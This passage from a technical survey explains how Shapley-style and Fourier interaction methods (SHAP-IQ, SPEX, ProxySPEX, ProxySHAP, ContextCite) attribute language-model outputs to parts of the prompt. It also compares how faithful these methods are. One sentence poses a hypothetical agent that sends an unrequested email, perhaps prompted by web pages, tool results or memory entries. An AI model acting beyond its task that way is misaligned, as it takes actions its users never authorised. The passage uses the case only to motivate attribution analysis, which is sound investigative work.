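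The indices disagree because they weight team sizes differently. In the game with 11 people, a pair has a derivative of +1.9 when alone, because a second person makes work possible at all. The derivative is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 with two or more. The Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to small teams and is positive. The Shapley index weights all team sizes equally, and the effects happen to cancel. The Banzhaf index puts almost all its weight on middling team sizes, where only the −0.1 from friction remains. All these values are correct, but someone who knows which team size is relevant has a reason to prefer one of them.

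Grabisch and colleagues show that the complete lists of Möbius, co-Möbius, Shapley and Banzhaf scores are each an invertible representation of the same game, so anyone who has one complete list can calculate the others without running the model again. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can calculate up to ten indices from one fitted surrogate, so comparing them takes little extra computation. An analyst can therefore check whether a pair's interaction keeps the same sign across indices and, if it doesn't, report how the interaction changes as more of the prompt is present.

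This reply is weaker for the reports people read, which usually stop at order two or three or show only the largest scores. A shortened list cannot be inverted, and the index determines what happens to the omitted terms. In the birthplace prompt, Shapley-Taylor spreads the missing −1 evenly over the pairs, while Faith-Shap subtracts 1/2 from each pair and adds 1/6 to each single sentence.

Prediction tests do not settle which treatment is right, because the choice of test masks favours particular indices. Kang and colleagues compared second-order surrogates on movie reviews of 32 to 63 words. Faith-Banzhaf reached an R² of 0.90 and Faith-Shap 0.82, while Shapley-Taylor scored −0.30, worse than guessing the average. On reading-comprehension passages of the same length, Faith-Banzhaf scored 0.53 and Faith-Shap 0.17. But the test masks kept or removed each word at random with equal probability,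 which is the condition Faith-Banzhaf optimises for. Estimating the interaction scores from a limited number of runs also adds errors unrelated to the definitions. A test on nearly complete prompts could rank the indices differently, and would be more relevant to someone deciding which passage to delete from a real prompt.

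## Estimating interactions without testing every combination

### Testing a few suspects exhaustively

Often only a few parts of the context are plausible causes of an output. If an agent sends an email that nobody asked for, for example, the candidates may be two web pages, a tool result and an entry in its stored memory. With $k$ candidates, an investigator can run the model on all $2^k$ combinations of them, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and calculate every interaction index for those candidates exactly. This takes 16 runs for four candidates and 1,024 for ten.

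An analyst can start with large elements, such as whole documents. Testing every combination of eight documents takes 256 runs, and the analyst can then split the important documents into paragraphs and test those. One run per combination is enough if the value function is the log-probability of a recorded output. If the value function is the rate at which an agent takes some action, each combination needs many runs.

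The main risk is an incomplete list of suspects. Anything not on the list stays in the prompt, so an unlisted copy of a fact can hide the effect of the listed copies. In the birthplace prompt, someone who suspected only A and B would run four combinations, all with C present. The output would depend only on A, so B would seem irrelevant. Choosing suspects by their leave-one-out scores makes an incomplete list more likely, because B and C both score zero and would both be left off.

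With about 20 or more candidate parts of the context, testing every combination usually takes too many runs, so an analyst has to estimate the scores from a sample of combinations.

### Sampling and regression

A simple estimator of the Shapley interaction puts the elements in a random order and computes the discrete derivative of each group whose members are adjacent. This wastes most of the runs, because with 14 elements any given pair is adjacent in only one in seven orders, and any given triple in about one in 30.

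In SHAP-IQ, every run contributes to every score. Fumagalli and colleagues rewrote the indices that satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry as a single sum over all possible prompts,

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S|-|S\cap T|}\;w\bigl(|T\setminus S|\bigr)\,\bigl[v(T)-v(\emptyset)\bigr],$$

where $w$ is the weight that the index gives to a surrounding set of that size. For a pair, a masked prompt counts positively if it keeps both elements or neither, and negatively if it keeps only one. The values $v(T)$ are the same for every group, so one set of runs serves them all. SHAP-IQ runs the smallest and largest prompts exhaustively where the budget allows and samples from the rest.

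The estimates are unbiased but can be very noisy. The chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ after $K$ runs is at most $\sigma^2/(K\varepsilon^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one run's contribution. For the Banzhaf index, where each element is kept or removed at random, each run contributes $\pm 2^{s}v(T)$ to the score of a group of size $s$. If the values are close to 1, getting a pair's score to within a standard error of 0.01 takes about 160,000 runs, and a triple's takes about 640,000, even if the true interaction is zero. Subtracting a good prediction of $v$ from every value first, as ProxySHAP does, reduces the noise.

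Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on movie reviews of 14 words with up to $2^{14}$ runs, enough to test every combination. SHAP-IQ estimated Shapley and Shapley-Taylor interactions more accurately than a method that uses random orders. For Faith-Shap, a regression did better on the reviews, while SHAP-IQ did better on a synthetic function with 30 elements. They concluded that no estimator is best in every case.

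Regression looks for the scores that best predict all the measured values together. KernelSHAP, the standard version for single elements, weights the masks so that the solution is the Shapley value. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, extended it to Shapley interactions one order at a time. They fit the single-element scores, fit pair scores to the errors that remain, and continue with triples. The pairs correct the prediction for any prompt that separates their members:

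$$\hat v_2(T)=\hat v_1(T)-\tfrac12\sum_{ij\ \text{split by}\ T} I(ij).$$

In the birthplace prompt, the Shapley values predict 2/3 when only A is present. Keeping only A splits the pairs AB and AC, which each have an interaction of 1/2, so the correction subtracts 1/4 for each. The new prediction is 1/6, closer to the true value of 0.

Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the full regression returns the Shapley interactions for pairs. They conjectured the same for larger groups, and the conjecture held in their numerical checks. On 14-word reviews, their method, KernelSHAP-IQ, did about as well as the best sampling method on pairs and better on triples. Errors in its single-element scores carry over into the pair scores, and from there into the triple scores.

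Ordinary regression also needs at least as many runs as it has unknown scores. With 20 elements, there are 1,350 scores for singles, pairs and triples. With 100 elements, there are 166,750. Kang and colleagues put the limit for existing interaction methods at about 20 elements, but that number partly reflects the practice of testing estimates against exact scores, which normally take $2^n$ runs for $n$ elements. The tests of KernelSHAP-IQ therefore used 8 to 16 elements with real models, and 20 and 40 with synthetic functions, whose exact scores are easy to compute. Limiting regression to singles and pairs keeps it feasible on longer prompts, since 100 elements have only 5,050 of them.

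A lasso regression, which penalises nonzero coefficients, can estimate the coefficients from fewer runs than there are coefficients if most of them are zero. Kang and colleagues recommend fitting Fourier coefficients this way when $n$ and the group size are small, and found that it usually predicted outputs better than the regressions for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. But this still requires listing every candidate group, and 100 elements have about 79 million groups of up to five.

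### SPEX: finding groups with an error-correcting code

SPEX estimates interactions without listing every candidate group of context parts. It assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that these belong to small groups. It chooses masks that let it identify those groups from the model's outputs, much as a receiver works out which bits of a message arrived wrong.

SPEX first adds the coefficients together in a small number of bins. It gives each element a random $b$-bit code and does one run for each of the $2^b$ possible $b$-bit labels. A run keeps an element if the element's code and the run's label both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. A Fourier transform of the runs' results gives $2^b$ numbers, the bins, each of which is the sum of many coefficients of the full function. A group's bin is found by combining its members' codes bit by bit, writing 1 where an odd number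 of them have a 1.

The birthplace prompt shows how this works with $b=2$. Let A have the code 01, B 10 and C 11. The four runs keep nothing, BC, AC and AB, and their values are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The coefficients of A and BC fall into the same bin, whose value is $-\tfrac38-\tfrac18=-\tfrac12$. The empty group and ABC share a bin with the value $\tfrac12$. B shares a bin with AC, and C shares one with AB. The coefficients in each of these two bins cancel to 0, so the bins look empty although each contains two coefficients.

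Collisions spoil this example because all eight coefficients are nonzero. When few coefficients are large, most of the large ones fall into separate bins. With $b=8$ there are 256 bins, and if 100 large coefficients fall into them at random, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of codes, which raises the chance that a given large coefficient is the only one in its bin at least once to about 97%.

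The experimenter next has to find out which group a bin contains. One way is to repeat all 256 runs with one element switched, so that it is absent where it was present and present where it was absent. The bin's value changes sign if that element belongs to the bin's group and stays the same otherwise. Switching every element in turn would reveal the whole group, but for 100 elements it would multiply the number of runs by 101.

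SPEX switches many elements at once, and the sign then shows whether the group contains an odd number of the switched elements. It chooses which elements to switch using a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code for repairing a few flipped bits in a transmitted message. Here, the members of the group take the place of the flipped bits. About $t\log_2 n$ switching patterns are enough to identify any group of up to $t$ of the $n$ elements, and the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, a standard decoding method, recovers the group from the signs.

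Small coefficients in the same bin act as noise and can make a sign wrong. Kang and colleagues prove that the basic decoder succeeds if the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. With $t=5$, it can identify a group of three despite two wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. They therefore add a second decoder that also tries flipping the least certain signs, those of the values closest to zero.

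Once SPEX has identified a group, it undoes the sign changes in the bin's values and averages them over all the patterns to estimate the group's coefficient. It then subtracts this coefficient from the group's bins in all three sets of codes. A bin that held two large coefficients may now hold only one, which SPEX can decode. SPEX repeats this process, called message passing, until it finds no new groups.

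The number of model calls is about

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\log_2 n,$$

where $C$ is the number of sets of codes. With the default settings of $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$, this is about 25,500 calls for 100 elements and 38,300 for 1,000. A more exact bound is $C(p+1)2^b$, where $p$ is the number of switching patterns. BCH codes come in fixed sizes, and the smallest that fits 100 elements with $t=5$ has 40 patterns, so the bound is 31,488. SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, so the calls can run in parallel. But it can't use early results to choose better masks.

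SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse. With many more than 256 large coefficients, most bins contain several, leaving too few bins with just one for the decoder to start from. Raising $b$ by one doubles both the number of bins and the computation needed. SPEX also has no general guarantee of working on real prompts. Kang and colleagues report that the sparse Fourier algorithm they started from failed on every problem they tried, and they left the theory of their improved version to later work.

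In their surrogates, only about $10^{-100}$ percent of the possible coefficients are nonzero. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because a text of 350 words has about $10^{105}$ possible coefficients, so any surrogate small enough to store would have a tiny percentage of nonzero ones. It would be better evidence if surrogates this small predicted the results of new ablations well.

### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

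Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduced the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as sparse. If a group of three has a large coefficient, some of the pairs and single elements inside it should have large coefficients too, so a search can start with small groups and build up to larger ones.

They measure this with the Direct Subset Rate. Let $\mathcal F_k$ be the $k$ groups with the largest coefficients. For each group in the list, the rate counts how many of the groups formed by removing one member are also in the list:

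$$\mathrm{DSR}=\frac1k\sum_{S\in\mathcal F_k}\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\{S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\}.$$

In the example, the list contains the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty group scores 1 by convention. The groups {1} and {2} also score 1, because removing their only member leaves the empty group, which is in the list. The group {1, 3} scores 1/2, because removing 3 leaves {1}, which is in the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The average of the four scores is 7/8.

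They took 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX on each until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9. The rate was above 80% for every list length they tried. Nearly all the groups could also be built up one member at a time, in some order, with every intermediate group in the list. The strictest test required every subset of a group to be in the list, and its rate fell as the list grew longer.

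These results support the method, but the measure is lenient. Any single element scores 1 as long as the empty group is in the list, so a list made up mostly of single elements gets a high rate even if its few larger groups have no hierarchy. A rate computed only over groups of two or more elements would be more informative. The tests also used only a small sentiment classifier and an image-text encoder, neither of which generates text.

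We can expect some hierarchy because the combinations that come up most naturally with documents, necessary facts and duplicated facts, are hierarchical in Fourier terms. If an output appears only when A and B are both present, the Fourier coefficients are −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and 1/4 for AB. The single coefficients are as large in magnitude as the pair's, although neither element does anything alone. The magnitudes are also equal when either element is enough to produce the output.

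An exact double negative gives the search no single-word effects to start from. Suppose a model rates a review positive when it contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and negative when it contains only one. Averaged over the cases where "fails" is present and absent, removing "never" changes nothing, and the same is true the other way around. Both single-word coefficients are therefore zero, and only the pair's coefficient is large. In real reviews, each word probably has some effect of its own, which gives the search a starting point.

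ProxySPEX begins with random masks that keep each element with probability one half, then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask. Each decision tree branches on whether one element is present, then on whether another is, until it reaches a leaf with a predicted value. The trees are trained one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Each split usually uses the element that most improves the prediction, so a tree easily finds an interaction between elements A and B if either is useful by itself.

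The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be calculated from the bottom up. Where the tree splits on element $i$, let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the coefficients of the branches for $i$ absent and $i$ present. For each group $S$ in the branches,

$$F(S)=\frac{F_0(S)+F_1(S)}2,\qquad F(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{F_0(S)-F_1(S)}2 .$$

A tree for the birthplace prompt could split on A first, then on B if A is present, then on C if B is absent. At the lowest split, C absent gives 0 and C present gives 1, so the coefficients are 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for C. Adding the split on B gives 3/4 for the empty group and −1/4 each for B, C and BC. Adding the split on A gives −3/8 for A, 1/8 for AB, −1/8 for BC and correct values for the other five groups, so three splits are enough to reproduce all eight coefficients.

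Real ensembles have hundreds or thousands of trees, and $T$ trees of depth $d$ can produce on the order of $T\cdot4^d$ coefficients. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients predicted outputs as well as the full set on the sentiment and captioning tasks. An optional last step refits the remaining coefficients to the original runs and keeps the new values if they predict better in cross-validation.

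The budget is $\alpha\,n\log_2 n$ calls, and the experiments used $\alpha$ from 2 to 8. This formula is based on an analogy with results on sparse signals and assumes that the number of large coefficients grows in proportion to prompt length. The table compares the methods. For regression, it gives the number of unknowns, which is the minimum number of runs needed without a sparsity assumption.

| Method | 20 elements | 100 elements | 1,000 elements |
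|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | about 1 million | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{301}$ |
| Regression, singles and pairs | 210 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| Regression, up to triples | 1,350 | 166,750 | about 167 million |
| SPEX, default settings | about 16,600 | about 25,500 | about 38,300 |
| ProxySPEX, α from 2 to 8 | about 170 to 690 | about 1,300 to 5,300 | about 20,000 to 80,000 |

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for the sentiment classifier and fivefold for the image-text model, because these models run quickly and fitting the trees also takes time.

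The formulas imply that ProxySPEX loses its advantage on long prompts. At $\alpha=8$, it uses more calls than SPEX with default settings once the prompt has more than 480 elements. But this comparison favors SPEX because it keeps SPEX at 256 bins for every prompt length. If the number of large coefficients grows with the prompt, SPEX also needs more bins, and so more calls, to stay accurate.

ProxySPEX does poorly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues built a synthetic function from ten random groups of five elements, with no coefficients for any smaller group, and boosted trees predicted it badly. No single element or pair improves the prediction, so tree fitting can't identify the right element to split on first. SPEX doesn't rely on hierarchy and should do better here, although with $t=5$ it tolerates little noise in groups of that size.

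### ProxySHAP: exact extraction and a correction

ProxySPEX has two sources of error even when the masks are good. It discards small coefficients, and it returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, addresses both.

It also fits boosted trees to masked runs, but it computes the chosen index directly from the leaves, without Fourier coefficients. A prompt reaches a leaf if it contains certain elements and lacks certain others. A group can have an interaction in a leaf only if all its members are among those elements. For the Shapley interaction, a leaf with value $c$ contributes

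$$c\cdot\frac{(-1)^u}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}},$$

where $u$ is the number of group members that must be absent, and $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of elements outside the group that must be present and absent.

In the birthplace tree, two leaves have the value 1. The first requires A and B to be present, and the second requires A and C to be present and B to be absent. For the pair AB, the first leaf contributes 1 and the second contributes −1/2, because B must be absent and C, which is outside the pair, must be present. The sum is 1/2, the correct Shapley interaction. For BC, only the second leaf contributes, and the score is −1/2.

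The time this takes for one group is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees, while the number of Fourier coefficients can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees. In most tests, direct extraction was between two and more than 10,000 times as fast. The speedup matters less for language models, where the model calls take most of the time. The larger benefit is that ProxySHAP can use deep trees without discarding anything.

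The correction relies on linearity. If $\hat v$ is the prediction of the trees, then

$$I(v)=I(\hat v)+I(v-\hat v).$$

ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by applying the SHAP-IQ estimator to the trees' errors on the same runs. If the trees fit well, the errors are small and so is the noise in the estimate. With all $2^n$ runs, the result is exact even if the trees fit badly.

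For longer prompts or larger groups, the correction can do more harm than good. Thies and colleagues prove that when the number of elements kept is drawn uniformly, the variance of the estimator for a Shapley interaction of order $k\ge2$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert_\infty^2\;n^{k-1}}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs and $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the function being estimated, which for the correction is the trees' error. For 100 elements, the factor $n^{k-1}$ is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. The bound can't be improved in general, because a constant function, which has no interactions at all, already produces this much variance. The theorem does not strictly apply to ProxySHAP, which uses the same runs to fit the trees and to correct them. Splitting the runs into two sets would remove that problem, but it made the estimates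 worse.

The ProxySHAP paper recommends using the correction mainly below 30 elements, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. In its tests on tabular data, the correction improved Shapley scores for pairs with up to 90 features, given enough runs. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 features, even with many runs. For Banzhaf interactions, the variance grows only with $\sqrt n$, but it also grows as $4^k$ with group size $k$. At 35,000 runs, the correction stopped helping Banzhaf pairs at around 35 features. ProxySHAP is therefore more practical without the correction for most prompts divided into sentences or words.

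Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and two other sampling methods on 54 datasets. They measured squared error against the exact interactions, usually over 30 explained examples per dataset. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error with both small and large budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exceptions were pairwise interactions in datasets with 33 to 36 features, where KernelSHAP-IQ could have lower error if the budget was large. For datasets with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 shallow trees worked much better than the default of 100 deeper ones.

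Only one dataset in the benchmark is text. It consists of 14-word movie reviews, short enough to test every combination of words in 16,384 runs. Forty-six of the other datasets are tables, five are image tasks and two are molecular graphs. In every dataset with more than 35 features, the model being explained is a set of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this favours ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees. They note that ProxySHAP kept its lead on other kinds of model, but most of those had 25 features or fewer.

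The test closest to a long prompt used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, with 60 to 72 image patches and words. Computing exact interactions was infeasible, so the test inserted and deleted elements in order of estimated importance and recorded how the model's score changed. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. With the correction, it took about ten times as long and did no better. The results make ProxySHAP a strong candidate for language models, but its accuracy on prompts with hundreds of sentences is still unknown.

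### Searching the surrogate for a set to remove

When a surrogate scores elements separately, the best set to delete is easy to find because it consists of the elements with the largest positive scores. Once the surrogate includes interactions, the best pair may not contain the best single element, and we can't check every group even if the surrogate is fast, since 1,000 elements form 8 trillion groups of five.

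Fast general-purpose software can solve the integer program that Butler and colleagues use for this search. Let $\hat m(R)$ be the surrogate's Möbius coefficients, and let $y_R$ be 1 if all of $R$ remains and 0 otherwise. To find the $r$ deletions that lower the prediction most, the program solves

$$\min_y\sum_R\hat m(R)\,y_R\quad\text{with}\quad y_R\le y_Q\ \text{ for } Q\subset R,\qquad \sum_{i\in R}y_i\le|R|-1+y_R,\qquad \sum_i y_i=n-r .$$

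The first condition prevents the program from counting a group as present when any member is missing, and the second forces it to count a group when every member is present. The third fixes the number of deletions. A surrogate with 200 Fourier terms of at most five elements needs no more than 6,400 variables for its groups, so solving the problem takes little time compared with running the language model. The paper's version finds the largest change in either direction by solving one minimisation and one maximisation.

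Extra conditions make the search more useful. For the birthplace prompt, the program minimises $y_{AB}+y_{AC}-y_{ABC}$. Setting $y_A=1$ forces it to keep A, so with two deletions it returns B and C. Forbidding the first answer and solving again gives an alternative.

Checking the surrogate's predictions against the language model is especially important for small deletions, because the surrogate was trained on prompts with about half of their content removed. Adding some nearly complete prompts to its training data would probably make these predictions more reliable.

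### Dependencies that random masks rarely reveal

Random masking can also miss redundancy, even when the interaction is simple. Suppose ten passages state the same fact and the output disappears only if all ten are gone. A mask that removes each element with probability one half removes all ten about once in 1,024 runs. For a prompt of 100 elements, ProxySPEX at $\alpha=8$ makes about 5,300 calls, and the output would disappear in around five of them. At $\alpha=2$, it would probably disappear in only one or two. With the default SPEX budget, it would disappear in about 25.

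In Fourier terms, the ten copies produce 1,023 coefficients for nonempty groups, each with a size of 1/1,024. Because these coefficients are all equally small, SPEX can't decode them individually, and pruning to 200 terms removes most of them. The surrogate can still have a high R² on new random masks if other parts of the prompt cause most of the variation in the output, since it can then predict the output well for almost every test mask without including the effect of the ten copies. Nothing in such a surrogate would lead the integer program to suggest deleting all ten.

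ProxySHAP chooses the number of kept elements uniformly, so all ten copies are absent much more often, in one run out of 11. But in a long prompt, about two thirds of those runs keep less than a tenth of the text, so the surrogate has to identify which of the many missing passages changed the output.

Looking for the copies directly takes less computation. A text search or a language model can group passages that state the same fact, and the experimenter can then treat each group as one element. Testing a group of ten copies takes a single joint ablation, and testing every combination of ten such groups takes 1,024 runs.

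## Do combinations predict outputs better than single scores?

To test whether combinations predict outputs better than single scores, researchers usually fit surrogates to some random ablations and check how well they predict others. If each element affected the output independently, a surrogate with one weight per element would predict as well as one that also includes interactions.

### What the tests measure

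Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues measure faithfulness by R² on random test masks:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat v(S)-v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2},$$

where $\hat v$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average output. They used 10,000 test masks per input for SPEX and 1,000 for ProxySPEX. Each mask removes about half of the elements, so a high R² means that the surrogate predicts heavily cut prompts well.

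Top-r removal tests the surrogate closer to the full prompt. The surrogate chooses the $r$ elements whose removal it predicts will change the output most, and the experimenter removes them and runs the model:

$$\mathrm{Rem}(r)=\frac{|v(N)-v(S^*)|}{|v(N)|},\qquad S^*=\underset{|S|=n-r}{\arg\max}\;|\hat v(N)-\hat v(S)|.$$

Dividing by $|v(N)|$ can let a few high-probability answers dominate an average. If $v$ is the log-probability of a one-token answer, a fall of 1 counts as about 1.4 when the answer originally had probability 0.5, but as about 100 when it had probability 0.99.

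Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two other measures, which Trinh and colleagues still describe as the existing ones for context attribution. The top-k log-probability drop removes the $k$ elements with the highest scores and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, adds up the scores $\tau_i$ of the elements that each random mask keeps and compares these sums with the actual probabilities $p$:

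$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{p(S_1),\dots,p(S_m)\bigr\},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\dots,\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\bigr\}\Bigr).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values.

A surrogate can rank the ablations correctly and still miss a strong interaction. Suppose an answer has probability 0.01 with neither of two sentences, A and B, 0.02 with only A, 0.03 with only B, and 0.90 with both. The best additive surrogate predicts −0.21, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.69, respectively. Its LDS is a perfect 1 because the ranking is correct, but its R² is only 0.68. The LDS alone would not reveal that the answer needs both sentences.

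### The case for single scores

ContextCite fits its weights by lasso regression on logits, using ablations that keep or remove each sentence with equal probability. In the Antarctic weather example, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 ablations were enough to fit a faithful surrogate. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted its predictions against the actual logits, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two important sentences. Because the two sentences' effects are nearly additive, a linear surrogate could predict the logits in all four clusters.

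With random masks of this kind, a lasso needs only on the order of $k\log d$ runs, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter. To check that $k$ is small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted those whose deletion changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. They found few such sentences, even in long contexts. But in a leave-one-out test like this, a sentence appears irrelevant if another sentence repeats its content.

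The main benchmark used up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. The tasks were to summarize news articles in CNN DailyMail, answer questions about a Wikipedia article in TyDi QA, and answer questions that combine facts from several documents in HotpotQA. The average context had 32 sentences in CNN DailyMail, 42 in HotpotQA and 166 in TyDi QA. The models were Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, with a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

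With only 32 ablations, ContextCite generally matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both the log-probability drop and the LDS. It improved further with up to 256 ablations. Attention weights performed almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few ablations.

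Llama-3-8B also answered questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, more accurately when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to keep only the most relevant parts of the context. For HotpotQA, they kept whole documents if they contained a high-scoring sentence, which would also keep many of the sentences it interacts with.

This is good evidence that single scores for sentences are informative and take little compute, but weaker evidence that sentences do not interact, because none of the competing methods had interaction terms. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that linearity fails when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few ablations to check the surrogate before trusting its scores.

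Later work has improved on ContextCite without adding interactions. Liaw and colleagues provided an error guarantee for leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite lacks, and tested their algorithm on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B. If a response gives a birth year and then an age, ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can calculate it from its own previous sentence. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this by tracing influence back through intermediate steps in conversations with agents. Using ContextCite recursively in this way improved every reported measure on all four models tested.

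### The case for interactions

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with single-score methods and interaction indices on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small text classifier, judged the sentiment of 160 movie reviews. Llama-3.2-3B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The researchers divided the reviews and DROP inputs into words and the HotpotQA inputs into sentences. The value function was the classifier's logit for the reviews and the log-perplexity of the original answer (its negative average log-probability per token) for the questions.

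The table gives the average R². The single-score column uses Banzhaf values, which Kang and colleagues estimated by regression on uniformly random masks. The pair column uses second-order Faith-Banzhaf, which they could run only on the shorter inputs.

| Task and unit | Number of elements | Single scores | Singles and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, words | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
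| Sentiment, words | 128–255 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| Sentiment, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, words | 128–255 | 0.43 | – | 0.67 |
| DROP, words | 256–511 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The single-score column best shows whether elements interact. Kang and colleagues fitted these surrogates to more than 20,000 runs per input, far more than the number of weights, so more runs would hardly improve them. An R² of 0.53 therefore means that about 47% of the variation in the output across these masks comes from interactions among the elements, even though the elements are whole sentences. SPEX explains only 10 of those 47 percentage points.

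Kang and colleagues describe the gain over single scores as up to 20% on long inputs, which corresponds roughly to a difference of 0.2 in R² in the table. The gain ranges from 0.24 on DROP passages of 128 to 255 words to 0.04 on passages of 256 to 511 words.

Other interaction methods sometimes outperform SPEX. On HotpotQA, a regression with all pairs did slightly better at 32 to 63 sentences, and one with all triples reached 0.72 at 16 to 31 sentences. SPEX is therefore useful mainly when there are too many groups to include them all in a regression.

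Kang and colleagues also tested inputs of 8 to 15 elements, where SPEX reached an R² of 1.00 on sentiment and 0.87 on HotpotQA. These two figures are weak evidence that SPEX can predict outputs for unseen masks, because the training runs covered most or all of the possible masks. But even with nearly every combination available, the best additive surrogate, which gives each element a single score, reached only 0.38 on HotpotQA.

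On top-r removal for inputs of 32 to 63 elements, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods on sentiment and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it outperformed all the single-score methods.

ProxySPEX gives more practical evidence because it uses far fewer runs. On average, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso regression fitted to the same number of masks. Butler and colleagues compared the two on 20 reviews and 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and 50 captioned images.

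As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving but the lasso stopped. The plateau suggests that single scores had reached their limit, because more masks would have helped the lasso if it had only lacked data. With the largest number of masks, removing the elements ProxySPEX chose also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso chose.

Kang and colleagues wrote that SPEX often surpassed linear models even with few masks, but Butler and colleagues found weaker results in their ProxySPEX experiments. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only when given many masks, and on the removal test it beat the lasso only for sentiment. The results may differ because the original comparison did not include a lasso on uniformly random masks, which makes good use of a small number of runs. For someone who can do only a few hundred runs, the evidence favours single scores over SPEX.

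### The trolley puzzle

GPT-4o mini got the altered trolley problem wrong 92.1% of the time. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people tied to the track. The reader can pull a lever to change its direction, but has not stretched and might strain a muscle doing so. The model has to answer true or false to the statement that the reader should not pull the lever, and the correct answer is "true".

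Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" as the value function. Shapley values attributed the error to the word "trolley" and suggested that the sentence about stretching helped. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and two occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original problem, where pulling the lever saves five lives, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version. Consistent with this, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) cites earlier findings that interactions among many words are often less stable than those among few, and are more likely to reflect overfitted patterns.

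In the same test, Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. The two models did about equally badly on the puzzle, but different words led to their errors. For Llama, Shapley values were negative for "pulling" and "lever" and positive for the words around them. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the stretching sentence and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

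The deletion supports SPEX's finding that the sentence hurt Llama's performance, which the positive Shapley scores obscured. However, an interaction method isn't needed to find this, because the puzzle has only three sentences and testing every combination would take eight conditions, including the deletion that raised accuracy. Most of Llama's errors also remained after the deletion. The GPT-4o mini case is a better argument for interaction methods, because the four words are spread over all three sentences and replacing them with synonyms nearly eliminated the errors.

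### Which words interact

The trolley puzzle is a single prompt. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) looks for general patterns by measuring interactions between pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text. The researchers used two old, small models: GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a missing one. They cut each sentence to 20 tokens and estimated a version of the Shapley-Taylor interaction for each pair. They calculated it for every dimension of the model's output and combined the results into one overall size, which shows how strongly two tokens interact but not whether the effect is synergy or redundancy.

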